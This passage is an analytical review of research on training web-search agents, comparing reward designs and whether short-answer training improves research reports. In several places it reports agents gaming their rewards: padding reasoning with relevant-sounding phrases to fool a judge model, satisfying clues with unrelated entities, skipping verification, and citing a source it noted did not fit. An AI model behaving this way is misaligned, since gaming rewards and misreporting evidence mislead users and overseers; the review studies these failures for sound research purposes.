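The 64,000-token limit can't be the whole explanation, because the agent trained with the evidence reward had the same limit and still gained from the extra room. Both agents made fewer tool calls at first, as they learned to stay within the limit. The number then rose slightly and fell again with the exact-match reward, but kept rising with the evidence reward. Some of the improvement may therefore come from searching longer. A run with a simple bonus for longer searches would help separate that effect from the effect of checking evidence.

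The weight $\alpha$ has a large effect on the score. At 128,000 tokens, the 4B agent scored 14.7 on BrowseComp with $\alpha = 0$ (plain GRPO), 13.0 with 0.1, 17.5 with 0.3 and 17.0 with 0.5. The dip at 0.1 suggests that single training runs can differ by a point or two by chance. Zhang and colleagues compared the weights on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, which may slightly inflate the scores for the chosen value.

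Removing the connection check lowered the score from 17.5 to 15.1, because the agent learned to satisfy statements with entities unrelated to the answer.

### What the agents skipped

To look for shortcuts directly, Zhang and colleagues scored the evidence in the three 30B agents' responses to BrowseComp questions that all three had solved. The questions averaged 10.1 statements each.

| Average per question | Fine-tuned | Exact-match reward | Evidence reward |
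|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Statements with every entity named | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Also supported by a cited page | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Also connected to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

After fine-tuning, 22% of the statements whose entities the agent named had no support in the pages it cited. Exact-match training raised that share to about 29%. With the evidence reward, it was 20%. Some improvement was likely because the evidence reward trained the agent on almost exactly this measure, and the agent still documented only about half of the clues.

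These counts cover what the agent wrote in its final response, which may leave out facts it checked. But in the examples the paper prints, the agent with exact-match training did skip the checking. One training question describes a charity that supports three health organizations and a city of stone buildings that was once a capital, then asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The exact-match agent found the road from the last few clues and answered correctly in round 21. In its reasoning it considered whether the city was Ottawa or St. Paul, but it left the city out of its response. The agent with the evidence reward took 41 rounds and identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and the charity as the foundation that supports Kingston's hospitals.

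For someone who only wants to know about the road, the shorter search is arguably better. Skipping clues becomes a problem when the last few don't settle the answer. One BrowseComp question describes a married pair of spies at length and asks for the nationality of a journalist whom one of them helped with a novel. After 37 rounds, the agent with exact-match training still hadn't identified either spy. It settled on David Ignatius, a well-known American author of spy novels, and answered "American", but the correct answer was "Australian". Guessing is particularly tempting on questions like this because there are few plausible nationalities.

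The agent with the evidence reward needed 54 rounds to identify the spies as Alexander Ulanovsky and Nadezhda Ulanovskaya, and the journalist as Godfrey Blunden. Zhang and colleagues present this attempt as a complete solution, but one of its citations doesn't fit the question. In the question, the husband blew his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers, while the cited article describes an old acquaintance recognizing him in Shanghai. The agent noted the difference in its reasoning but cited the article as support anyway. The reward may encourage this lapse, since it gives credit for supported clues but not for admitting doubt.

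### Partial credit for wrong answers

An earlier method adds information about failures instead of successes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, point out that an exact-match reward gives a near miss, such as identifying the curator but naming the wrong museum, the same score as a complete failure.

Their method, E-GRPO, gives such attempts partial credit. The program that generated the question keeps a list of the entities it used, such as Marten Voss for the museum question. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1. A wrong attempt gets 0.3 times the share of listed entities that appear in the agent's reasoning, divided by the highest share for any attempt in the group. Attempts with formatting errors or excessive length get 0.

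Zhao and colleagues checked whether attempts that name more of these entities are more likely to be correct. A 7B WebSailor agent made eight attempts at each question. Correct attempts mentioned more of the entities than wrong ones on 1,939 questions and fewer on 487. In their training runs, E-GRPO outperformed plain GRPO on all four deep-research benchmarks at both model sizes. On BrowseComp, it raised the 7B agent's score from 6.3 to 9.3 and the 30B agent's from 12.3 to 12.9.

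The program looks for exact strings because a judge model was too easy to exploit. In early tests, the agent learned to pad its reasoning with relevant-sounding phrases, and the judge gave it credit for entities it hadn't found. The program checks only the agent's reasoning, not the search results, because a name can appear in a snippet without the agent picking it out.

But an agent can mention an entity without establishing a fact about it. One of the paper's questions asks for the polar explorer Karl Weyprecht, and an agent trained with plain GRPO answered Julius von Payer, who led the same expedition. The agent's reasoning mentions two of the three listed entities, but one of them, the Founder's Medal of the Royal Geographical Society, appears only as an award that Payer might have won. Under E-GRPO, this attempt would earn 0.2 if another attempt in the group mentioned all three.

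A partial reward of 0.2 or 0.3 can affect training as much as the 1 for a correct answer, because GRPO compares attempts only within their group. Suppose none of eight attempts finds the Skelhaven Museum. Six receive 0, and two name the wrong museum but mention Voss and receive 0.3 each. Each of those two gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if both had been correct and received 1. Training would reinforce everything in them, including the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues count it as a benefit that their method can learn from groups with no correct attempt. This helps if finding Voss is the hard part, but it is a risk if the agent's main fault is settling on an answer too early.

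Zhang and colleagues found that this risk was serious in their own method. When they gave credit for evidence to wrong attempts as well as correct ones, the 4B agent's BrowseComp score at 128,000 tokens fell from 17.5 to 13.3, slightly below the 14.1 it had after fine-tuning alone. They attribute the drop to groups with few correct attempts or many overlong ones, which are common early in training.

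Their test of E-GRPO gave mixed results. At 128,000 tokens, it beat plain GRPO on two of four benchmarks with the 30B agent and on three of four with the 4B agent, but scored slightly lower on BrowseComp with both agents. Neither paper offers a neutral comparison, since each presents its own method as the better one.

Researchers also interpret search length differently. Agents trained with E-GRPO made fewer tool calls than those trained with plain GRPO, and Zhao and colleagues describe this as greater efficiency. Zhang and colleagues treat falling tool calls under plain GRPO as a sign of shortcuts. Either interpretation can be right, depending on whether the agent drops redundant searches or necessary ones, and you can't tell which from the number of tool calls.

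### A test on reports

Zhang and colleagues also tested their agents on DeepResearch Bench, where an agent writes research reports on PhD-level tasks and a judge model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores the reports against rubrics. During reinforcement learning, the agents had trained only on short-answer questions. All versions of a given size started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same questions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward fairly well.

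| Training | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 33.81 | 37.51 |
| Then exact-match reward | 34.79 | 39.30 |
| Then E-GRPO | 36.59 | 36.12 |
| Then evidence reward | 37.51 | 41.99 |

Exact-match training raised report scores by one or two points, and the evidence reward raised them by about four. The 30B agent with the evidence reward scored above Tongyi DeepResearch (40.46) but below OpenAI's deep research (46.45). Its largest gain over fine-tuning was in insight, from 28.85 to 35.87, and its smallest was in following instructions, from 46.77 to 48.51.

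It's odd that a reward for documenting clues should help insight most. An agent that collects more material may have more to analyse, or the evidence reward may lead to longer and more detailed responses, which the judge model scores higher. The published comparison doesn't control for length or give margins of error. It also doesn't check whether the links in the reports support the sentences they accompany, which is the most obvious test for this method. The results are therefore decent evidence that a better reward on short-answer questions can improve report scores, but weak evidence that it makes reports more accurate.

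### Another group's results

Luo and colleagues compared the evidence reward with plain GRPO on the same two base models, using different training data and a different judge. They tested with 128,000 tokens of context. The xbench columns show results on two editions of xbench-DeepSearch.

| Agent and reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | xbench 2505 | xbench 2510 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
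| 4B, exact match | 6.7 | 16.7 | 34.8 | 62.7 | 15.7 |
| 4B, evidence | 7.0 | 20.1 | 38.2 | 64.0 | 13.7 |
| 30B, exact match | 10.3 | 22.4 | 42.7 | 57.6 | 20.1 |
| 30B, evidence | 10.4 | 23.7 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 17.6 |

In Luo and colleagues' tests, the evidence reward helped on four of the five benchmarks and hurt on the newer edition of xbench. Its average gain over exact match was 1.3 points for the 4B agent and 1.8 for the 30B agent, compared with 8.0 and 6.0 in Zhang and colleagues' tests with the same amount of context. The gain almost disappeared on BrowseComp. Luo and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had less reason to tune this one, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Zhang and colleagues' gains depended heavily on their setup.

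Exact-match training also did better in their experiment. It beat fine-tuning on all five benchmarks at both sizes, so the gain doesn't always vanish at 128,000 tokens. But they saw the same sharp fall in tool calls, and the share of needed facts that the agent found didn't rise steadily.

Their own method gives credit to individual steps. If the museum question depends on five facts, the first turn to reveal each one gets a reward of 0.2. The program compares that turn with others made when the agent had found the same facts, then adds the result to the ordinary advantage. If an attempt identifies Voss on its fifteenth turn but later names the wrong museum, that turn can still get some credit, while the final mistake counts against the whole attempt. Average scores were 5.0 points higher than with plain GRPO for the 4B agent and 3.6 points higher for the 30B agent. *STAMP* (2026) similarly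 uses citations to trace each supporting document back to the step that first found it.

### What the clues leave out

The criteria for all these rewards come from the generated question or the facts behind it. *SciLENS* (2026) derives its criteria from the record of edits that made a simple question harder, but they still concern how to solve the harder question.

An agent that finds the journal article on polyphony would still have to document the concert tour and the film to get the full evidence score, even though that extra work is pointless. The reward also doesn't check any claims the agent adds beyond the clues. An agent could correctly document all five facts about the Skelhaven Museum, invent a visitor count, and still earn a score of 1.

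The evidence score doesn't depend on the quality of the sources either. For the spy question, the agent relied partly on a fan-run wiki and a personal blog. If sources disagree about whether the museum opened in 1924 or 1926, either date supports "opened in the 1920s", and the agent isn't rewarded for mentioning the disagreement.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) combines a score for citing every necessary step, and a penalty for irrelevant citations, with a separate reward for declining to answer. That last reward applies to the answer as a whole, but a report writer more often needs to answer most of a request and say which part remains uncertain.

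An open-ended request, such as the one about how small maritime museums have survived, contains hardly any clues to turn into statements. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not apply directly to open-ended training questions, which leave some requirements unstated. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instead builds the criteria for a report from a tree of evidence on the subject.

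## Measuring whether the skill carries over to reports

A fair test of transfer varies only the training. Researchers train one of two copies of the same model on questions like the one about the Skelhaven Museum and leave the other unchanged. Both copies then write reports on the same topics, such as how small maritime museums survived the decline of their ports, using the same search tools, prompt and token limit. The same judge model grades all the reports. If the trained copy writes better reports, the training is probably the reason.

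Training a third copy on reports makes the result easier to interpret. A two-point gain from training on short-answer questions is large if training on reports adds three points, but small if it adds twenty.

Few published comparisons isolate the effect of training tasks, because most compare finished agents that also differ in many other ways. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how much those other differences can matter. GPT-5 averaged 51.3 out of 100 on four report benchmarks with one search setup and 65.8 with another. WebThinker, an open 32B agent, averaged 28.9 in its default mode and 50.2 when it followed a fixed procedure for writing reports. The model was the same in both modes, and the 21.3-point gain is larger than most effects of training.

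### Finished agents on four report benchmarks

Shao and colleagues trained an agent, DR Tulu-8B, mainly on reports and compared it on four benchmarks with open agents whose reinforcement learning had used short-answer questions. ScholarQA-CS2 has 100 questions about scientific literature, and ResearchQA has 776 from many academic fields. DeepResearch Bench has 100 general research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. They also used 1,000 of HealthBench's medical conversations. On all four benchmarks, a judge model scores responses against rubrics that people wrote or checked. HealthBench scores can fall below zero because its rubrics deduct points for harmful content.

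| Agent | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher, 7B | 26.9 | −13.0 | 19.4 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, free to search | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, one search | 40.4 | 16.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| WebExplorer, 8B | 42.5 | 33.7 | 64.8 | 36.7 | 44.4 |
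| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| DR Tulu, 8B | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

The table can't show whether short-answer training harmed the reports of ASearcher and Search-R1. Both score far below the untrained Qwen3-8B, but they are 7B agents, so they can't have started from that model, and the table has no scores for the models they did start from. Those models may have written poor reports before any search training.

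WebExplorer is a more useful case because, if it started from Qwen3-8B, as its size suggests, the two untrained rows show roughly what it could do before training. It averages 12.5 points more than the untrained model when that model can search freely with the tools Shao and colleagues provide. This looks like transfer, since WebExplorer was trained on short-answer questions and writes better reports.

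The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline, though. In the one-search version, a program searches once for the text of the request and pastes the ten best snippets into the prompt. Qwen3-8B does better this way than with free searching on three of the four benchmarks, presumably because it handles long searches badly. Against this baseline, WebExplorer's lead is 7.9 points instead of 12.5, and on DeepResearch Bench it is 3.4 points instead of 18.5. Some of WebExplorer's gain may therefore come from a better ability to manage long searches, which the one-search version doesn't require.

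A lead over the base model also combines the effects of reinforcement learning with those of fine-tuning to imitate a stronger model. The stronger model's habits of explaining and organizing could improve reports even if the short-answer reward contributed nothing. In DR Tulu, fine-tuning alone, mostly on trajectories from GPT-5, raised the average score from 31.9 to about 54. Many of those trajectories ended in long reports, so an agent that imitates only short answers would probably gain less, but WebExplorer's final score doesn't show how much of its gain came from each stage.

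### What missing citations do to the comparison

DR Tulu scores 15.6 points higher than Tongyi DeepResearch with a model about a quarter of the size, but much of that lead comes from citations. None of the other open agents in the comparison cites sources in its reports, and ScholarQA-CS2 scores citations directly.

That benchmark combines four measures: how much of the rubric the response covers, how much of the response is relevant, whether the citations support the text, and whether the claims that need citations have them. The four appear to count equally, because reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's scores on them by 11.0, 7.8, 25.2 and 20.0 points, and the average of these, 16.0, is exactly its overall gain. If so, an agent without citations can score at most 50, because it gets 0 on two measures. Tongyi's 46.5 then means an average of 93 on the two measures of content, which is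 excellent.

Without ScholarQA-CS2, DR Tulu averages 58.0 and Tongyi 51.2, so the lead shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.8. Someone choosing an agent should care about the larger lead, because a report without sources is hard to trust. But an agent that never had a reason to print citations may still have found the right pages, so the smaller lead is more informative for judging whether search practice improved the content of reports.

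Even the smaller lead may be slightly inflated. Shao and colleagues ran Tongyi and WebExplorer with their developers' software but replaced the usual web-page summarizer with Qwen3-8B. A weaker summarizer could have left out facts that the reports needed.

They claim in their abstract that training on short-answer questions "does not extend to realistic long-form tasks". The table supports only the weaker claim that agents trained this way write worse reports than an agent trained on reports. Short-answer training may still have improved their reports, as WebExplorer's results suggest.

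### Two agents with the same base model

*QUEST* removes one of these confounds. Its main agent has a newer base model, but its developers also trained QUEST-30B from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the base model of Tongyi DeepResearch. QUEST's training included reports and other tasks with several requirements, whereas Tongyi's question data had single answers. The tasks in Mind2Web 2 and WideSearch fall between short answers and reports. Mind2Web 2 tasks have explicit requirements, and the evaluation checks the pages the agent cites. WideSearch tasks require broad collections of facts.

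| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | QUEST-30B |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 43.4 | 37.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| GAIA | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mind2Web 2 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| WideSearch | 37.3 | 54.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench (reports) | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| LiveResearchBench (reports) | 56.3 | 74.1 |

Tongyi does better than QUEST-30B on three of the four tests with short answers, but worse on every test that needs a longer response. Both models start from the same base model, so Tongyi's advantage on BrowseComp and its weaker reports must come from what the developers did afterwards. *QUEST* concludes that an agent's abilities reflect the data it was trained on.

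But the training tasks weren't the only difference. QUEST learned partly from Tongyi's trajectories, so it already had some of the benefits of Tongyi's short-answer training. GPT-5.2 polished the reports in those trajectories and GPT-5-mini added citations before QUEST learned to imitate them. For open-ended requests, the training rubrics had the same four headings as DeepResearch Bench (comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction following). GPT-5-mini also condenses QUEST's notes at run time whenever the context fills up.

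Because of these complications, the comparison can't measure how much short-answer training contributes to reports. But QUEST's example reports mostly came from searches that Tongyi had carried out, with a different model improving the writing. If an agent trained on those examples writes better reports than Tongyi, Tongyi's searching was probably good enough to support better reports than it wrote. This is only a hint, because QUEST's later reinforcement learning may have improved its searching too.

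The 17.8-point gap on LiveResearchBench is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. QUEST-35B, with the newer base model, beats QUEST-30B on the other seven benchmarks but scores six points lower on this one. Two report benchmarks can also rank the same pair of agents in opposite order. OpenResearcher, another open agent in the comparison, beats Tongyi by 5 points on LiveResearchBench but loses to it by 5 on DeepResearch Bench.

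People did agree with the judge models that QUEST's reports are better than Tongyi's. Four annotators ranked unlabelled reports from four agents on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench. QUEST's average rank was 2.29 and Tongyi's was 3.79, where 4 is the worst. With an average that low, Tongyi's report must have come last at least 79% of the time. (The other two agents were current versions of OpenAI's and Google's deep research products. The ranking doesn't specify which version of QUEST took part, and if it was the 35B version, the newer base model explains some of the difference.)

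QUEST's smaller versions also suggest that finding facts and writing reports are partly separate skills. The developers fine-tuned models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on the same data. Even the smallest was competitive on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, but it fell far behind the larger ones on both report benchmarks. This comparison varies the model's size rather than its training, so it doesn't measure transfer, but it does show that a model can score well on short answers and still write poor reports.

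### Changing only the training tasks

*KARL* comes much closer to the fair test. Databricks trained one copy of the base model GLM 4.5 Air only on BrowseComp-style questions and another only on requests for biomedical reports, with the same training algorithm, single search tool and overall software. Databricks then evaluated both copies on the same six tests.

TREC-Biogen tests report writing with 65 questions, such as what evidence there is that mRNA vaccines work against new COVID-19 variants. The agent searches a fixed collection of abstracts and writes several paragraphs. For every test, *KARL* breaks the reference answer into facts and scores the response by how many it contains. The reference answer has one fact for a short-answer question and about seven for a TREC-Biogen question.

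Databricks didn't train either copy on the other four tests. FinanceBench questions require a figure from a company's financial reports, often after a calculation. FreshStack questions require solutions to software problems. PMBench questions require every relevant fact in a company's internal notes, and QAMPARI questions require every entity that meets a condition, such as every country that has won the football World Cup.

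| Test | Facts per answer | Base model | Trained on short answers | Trained on reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 1 | 44.7 | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| TREC-Biogen (reports) | 7.1 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 85.0 |
| FinanceBench | 1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| FreshStack | 3.1 | 52.9 | 51.6 | 56.7 |
| PMBench | 10.5 | 33.4 | 32.4 | 37.5 |
| QAMPARI | 14.7 | 45.9 | 44.1 | 50.8 |

Short-answer training added 14.9 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 2.0 on reports. Report training added 19.0 points on reports, so the base model had plenty of room to improve on them. The base model's reports cover roughly 4.7 of the seven facts, the short-answer agent's 4.8 and the report agent's 6.0. Databricks concludes that neither kind of training transfers to the other task.

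The 2.0-point gain could easily be due to chance. If the standard deviation of scores across questions is 25 points, which is a reasonable guess, an average over 65 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. Comparing two agents on the same questions removes some of this noise, but probably not enough to make a 2-point gain convincing. The 19-point gain is far too large to be due to chance.

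Still, the small gain agrees with Zhang and colleagues' open-web test of evidence rewards, in which plain exact-match training raised scores on DeepResearch Bench by one or two points. The two tests differ in base model, search tool, subject and scoring. Each result is weak evidence alone, but together they make a small positive effect more likely than a large or a harmful one.

*KARL* gives 62.3 as the average of the short-answer agent's first two scores, but they average 63.8. The error seems to be in the average, not the scores, because the reported average over all six tests matches the individual scores.

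### Agents that stop at one fact

On the four tests not used in training, short-answer training helped on FinanceBench, where the answer is also a single fact, and slightly hurt on the three that require several facts. Report training added between 3.8 and 4.9 points on each of those three tests and lowered the FinanceBench score by 4.4.

A plausible explanation is that each agent learned when to stop. An agent that practises on questions like the one about the Skelhaven Museum is rewarded for identifying one museum, and nothing it finds afterwards adds to the score. An agent that practises on reports gets more credit for each further fact. When asked for all the museums in former customs houses, the short-answer agent is therefore more likely to stop early than the report agent. On FinanceBench, extra facts earn nothing, and looking for them may distract from the calculation.

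A habit of collecting more facts explains the report agent's results better than Databricks's view that its training teaches general search behaviour. Databricks cites the agent's gains on FreshStack and QAMPARI, but better general searching should also have helped on BrowseComp-Plus and FinanceBench, where the agent got worse. The evidence for the fact-collecting explanation is thin, however. FinanceBench has 150 questions and PMBench has 57, so a change of four points is about six questions on FinanceBench and two or three on PMBench. QAMPARI, with 1,000 questions, gives the firmest result. Report training raised the score there by 4.9 points, while short-answer training lowered it by 1.8.

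Short searches may also explain why so little of the skill transferred to reports. The median attempt at a report took four steps in the first round of training and six in the second, far fewer than for BrowseComp-style questions. The short-answer agent's biggest gain came from summarizing its own history, which a six-step search hardly requires.

### Good searchers and good writers

Models that score well on BrowseComp often write good reports too, even though short-answer training helps reports so little. *KARL* also gives scores for ten models without Databricks' training, from GLM 4.5 Air to Claude Opus 4.6. Their scores on BrowseComp-Plus and on the biomedical reports have a correlation of about 0.57. Claude Opus 4.6 scores highest on both, with 75.9 on BrowseComp-Plus and 79.9 on the reports.

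This correlation doesn't show that improving one skill improves the other. Larger models with better general training tend to do better at almost everything, which alone would produce a correlation. There are also exceptions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores well below GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus (45.8 vs. 68.3) but above it on reports (72.4 vs. 68.2).

A benchmark becomes less predictive once a developer trains a model on questions in its style. Short-answer training raised GLM 4.5 Air's BrowseComp-Plus score by 14.9 points and its report score by two. Based on how the two scores vary across the ten models, a BrowseComp-Plus gain that large should have come with a report gain of almost five points.

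### How far KARL's result applies

The report agent's score of 85.0 is probably too high. Databricks generated the report requests for training using examples from the 65 test questions, four at a time. It then removed exact copies and paraphrases, but the remaining requests resembled the test in style and subject. This affects the estimate of how much improvement was available, but not the short-answer agent's score of 68.0 on reports.

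The setting is also narrower than what users usually mean by deep research. The agent had one search tool and a fixed collection, so it never had to choose between a museum's website and an unreliable blog, open a long document, or notice that a page was out of date. If short-answer practice on the live web teaches those skills, this experiment couldn't detect it.

The scoring measures only part of a report's quality. A response gets credit for each reference fact it contains, whether or not it is well organized, and longer responses have more chances to include those facts. If anything, this should favour transfer, because short-answer questions train fact-finding most directly. A test that also scored structure and judgement would favour the short-answer agent less. The small gain is therefore notable.

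The choice of base model is perhaps the most important limit of these experiments. The best argument for transfer is about agents that stop searching too early, but GLM 4.5 Air tended to search for too long, and Zhang and colleagues' agents had already learned to make long searches by imitation before their reinforcement learning began. Neither experiment tested a model that stops too early, and practice on hard questions might improve such a model's reports much more. The evidence is fairly good that short-answer training adds little to the reports of an agent that already searches persistently.

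### Imitating short answers or long ones

Shao and colleagues also varied the training tasks during fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. Their full set has about 16,000 trajectories, with about 10,250 ending in long answers and 5,800 in short ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on the full set, the long answers only and the short answers only.

Removing the long answers from training substantially lowered scores on every report benchmark. Removing the short answers hardly changed report scores but noticeably lowered scores on short-answer tests, particularly 2WikiMultihopQA. Shao and colleagues conclude that short-answer examples alone don't reliably transfer to open-ended research. The results also suggest that training on short answers barely improves reports when the model also trains on long ones.

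The long-answer trajectories also contain more than three times as many words in total as the short-answer ones. But this is unlikely to explain the result, because a random 5% of the full set, which would include only about 500 long answers, was enough for a large improvement on reports. A small number of long-answer examples evidently improves reports more than thousands of short-answer ones.

A more serious objection is that imitation teaches a model the form of an answer as well as how to search for it. A model trained on 5,800 trajectories that end in a name or a date will tend to end its own that way, and a one-line response to a request for a report scores badly however good the research was. Reinforcement learning on short answers seems to carry less of this risk. KARL's short-answer agent learned from its own attempts, and its report score didn't fall.

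The short-answer examples were also mostly easy. Only 916 of them imitate BrowseComp, and these average 8.6 tool calls each. The others come from sources such as HotpotQA and average between two and four calls. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the hard, obfuscated questions that other projects rely on, and more about ordinary factual ones.

### From reports back to short answers

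Training on reports might also improve short answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu only on requests for long answers. They tested it on three sets of short-answer questions before and after this stage.

| Test | Qwen3-8B with search | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 70.5 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 44.0 | 66.5 | 68.9 |
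| WebWalkerQA | 27.9 | 31.9 | 39.0 |
| Average | 47.5 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

The fine-tuning data included short answers, so the gain from fine-tuning isn't transfer. The further 3.3 points come from training only on reports. More than two thirds of those points come from WebWalkerQA, whose questions require navigating websites. The change on SimpleQA could easily be due to chance with a sample of 1,000 questions, and the change on 2WikiMultihopQA is borderline.

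This seems to contradict KARL, whose report agent lost 2.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus. That loss is only about six questions out of 230, so it may be chance. The tests also require different amounts of searching. An agent can answer most SimpleQA questions with a search or two, and any training that makes it read pages more carefully should help. BrowseComp-Plus requires long searches, and neither project's agent got much practice at those in report training. DR Tulu could make at most ten tool calls per attempt during training, and KARL's report requests typically took about five steps.

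DR Tulu's result on Mind2Web 2 suggests that its search ability doesn't extend to demanding tasks. *QUEST* tested it on the benchmark's 120 tasks and measured a success rate of 1.6%, or about two tasks, compared with 16.7% for Tongyi DeepResearch. Yet DR Tulu outscores Tongyi by about five points on DeepResearch Bench. Evidently, one agent can write better reports than another on open requests and still be far worse at meeting a list of exact requirements.

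This doesn't show that report training made DR Tulu worse at such tasks. DR Tulu is a much smaller model than Tongyi, and there is no Mind2Web 2 score for the untrained Qwen3-8B for comparison. DR Tulu also cites snippets by identifier rather than by web address. If the testers didn't convert these citations, it may have failed some tasks because the grader couldn't find its sources. Report training appears to help modestly with easy factual questions. There is no good evidence that it helps with hard searches, and some weak evidence that it doesn't.

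## What a report needs that a one-line answer never tests

An exact-match reward depends only on the final answer. One response to the question about the Skelhaven Museum might name the museum and discuss its disputed opening year, while another might give only the name. Both earn the same reward, and GRPO assigns them the same advantage, so training does not favour the fuller response.

This doesn't mean that such training improves only final answers. On average, it makes a habit more common whenever

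$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{habit}) > P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no habit})$$

The table sorts an agent's abilities by how they affect the reward.

| Effect on the reward | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Earn it directly | Identifying the right entity, giving the right date |
| Help to earn it | Rewording a failed search, tracking which clues remain, noticing that a page is about a different museum |
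| None, or a slightly harmful one | Deciding what a question covers, gathering every important fact, reporting disagreements, drawing conclusions, organizing text, stating uncertainty |

Training can even weaken the abilities in the last row, because an attempt that does more research than the answer requires is more likely to reach its length limit.

Yet people judge reports largely by these abilities. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 16 experts to choose the better report in each pair, using criteria such as usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the request. For a given final answer, none of these qualities changes an exact-match reward.

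### What goes wrong in reports

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by Dingling Zhang, He Zhu and colleagues at the phone maker OPPO, classifies the failures in about 1,000 reports under 14 labels. The table groups eleven of those labels by the ability the report lacked.

| Ability | Failure labels | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Covering what the user asked for | Misunderstood request, departure from the specification | 21.3% |
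| Breadth | Too little information gathered, scope too narrow | 17.2% |
| Checking and combining sources | No verification, poor integration | 11.6% |
| Analysis | Shallow analysis, lack of rigour | 15.4% |
| Keeping to the evidence | Fabricated content | 19.0% |
| Organization | Poor structure, repetitive padding | 4.8% |

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines reports on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench for three kinds of failure. It compares Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, with Step-DeepResearch, running on StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash.

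| Failure | Open Deep Research | Step-DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|
| Drifts away from the request | 51 | 7 |
| Makes claims that the evidence doesn't support | 25 | 80 |
| Ignores contradictions or relies too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

The judge, GPT-5, graded reports that it had also written, which may have helped Open Deep Research. Neither study isolates the effect of short-answer training, and both include agents whose training was much broader. They are therefore evidence of what reports require, but only indirect evidence of what an exact-match reward fails to teach.

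### Deciding what the question covers

Each clue in the Skelhaven question is a condition that the answer must meet. But when a user asks how small maritime museums have survived the decline of their ports, the agent must decide which countries and decades to include, and whether a museum that moved into the town library counts as having survived. The dataset statistics in *KARL* show how different the two tasks are.

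| Average per question | BrowseComp-Plus | TREC-Biogen (reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the question in tokens | 123.2 | 15.6 |
| Relevant passages | 2.9 | 50.0 |
| Facts required in the answer | 1.0 | 7.1 |

The short-answer question is almost eight times as long as the request for a report, although its answer is a single fact. The question probably requires more reading than 2.9 passages, since Chen and colleagues found about six documents per question that support a clue, though that is still far fewer than 50.

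Short-answer training gives an agent some practice at keeping a request in mind. An agent that forgets a clue after 40 searches is more likely to give a wrong answer and earn no reward. But the agent gets no comparable practice at following instructions about the response itself, such as a request for a two-page comparison that a town council could use. Yu and colleagues found that Open Deep Research often lost track of such constraints and formatting instructions as it gathered more evidence.

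Tongyi DeepResearch's results in the OPPO study are hard to interpret. Experts had lengthened the requests from DeepResearch Bench and written three to five checklist items for each. Tongyi met 67.5% of the items, the second-highest figure among 13 entries, but its reports scored 30.1 for overall quality, the lowest. The judge that scored overall quality also gave Tongyi the lowest mark for following instructions, even though its checklist result suggests it followed them well. It is therefore unclear whether Tongyi scored poorly because it satisfied the explicit conditions and neglected everything else.

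### Breadth, and when to stop

A short-answer question is finished once a candidate satisfies every clue, but a request for a report gives no such signal. A simple model shows the difficulty. Suppose a good report needs seven facts, each relevant passage contains one of them, and all seven are equally common. An agent that reads $n$ relevant passages at random will find on average

$$7\left(1 - (6/7)^n\right)$$

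facts, or 5.5 after ten passages and 6.7 after twenty. The second ten passages add little more than one fact, and most of them repeat what the agent already has. The agent also doesn't know that there are seven facts, so with six in hand it can't tell whether it has finished. In practice some facts are much rarer than others, and these take longer to find.

A human researcher might stop when new sources mostly repeat old ones. An agent could learn this rule, but an exact-match reward gives it no reason to, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether the agent stops at the first page that settles it or reads ten that confirm it.

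In the OPPO study, gathering too little information accounts for 16.3% of failures, more than any other label except fabrication. Too narrow a scope accounts for only 0.9%. Apparently the agents usually choose a sensible range of topics and then read too little about them.

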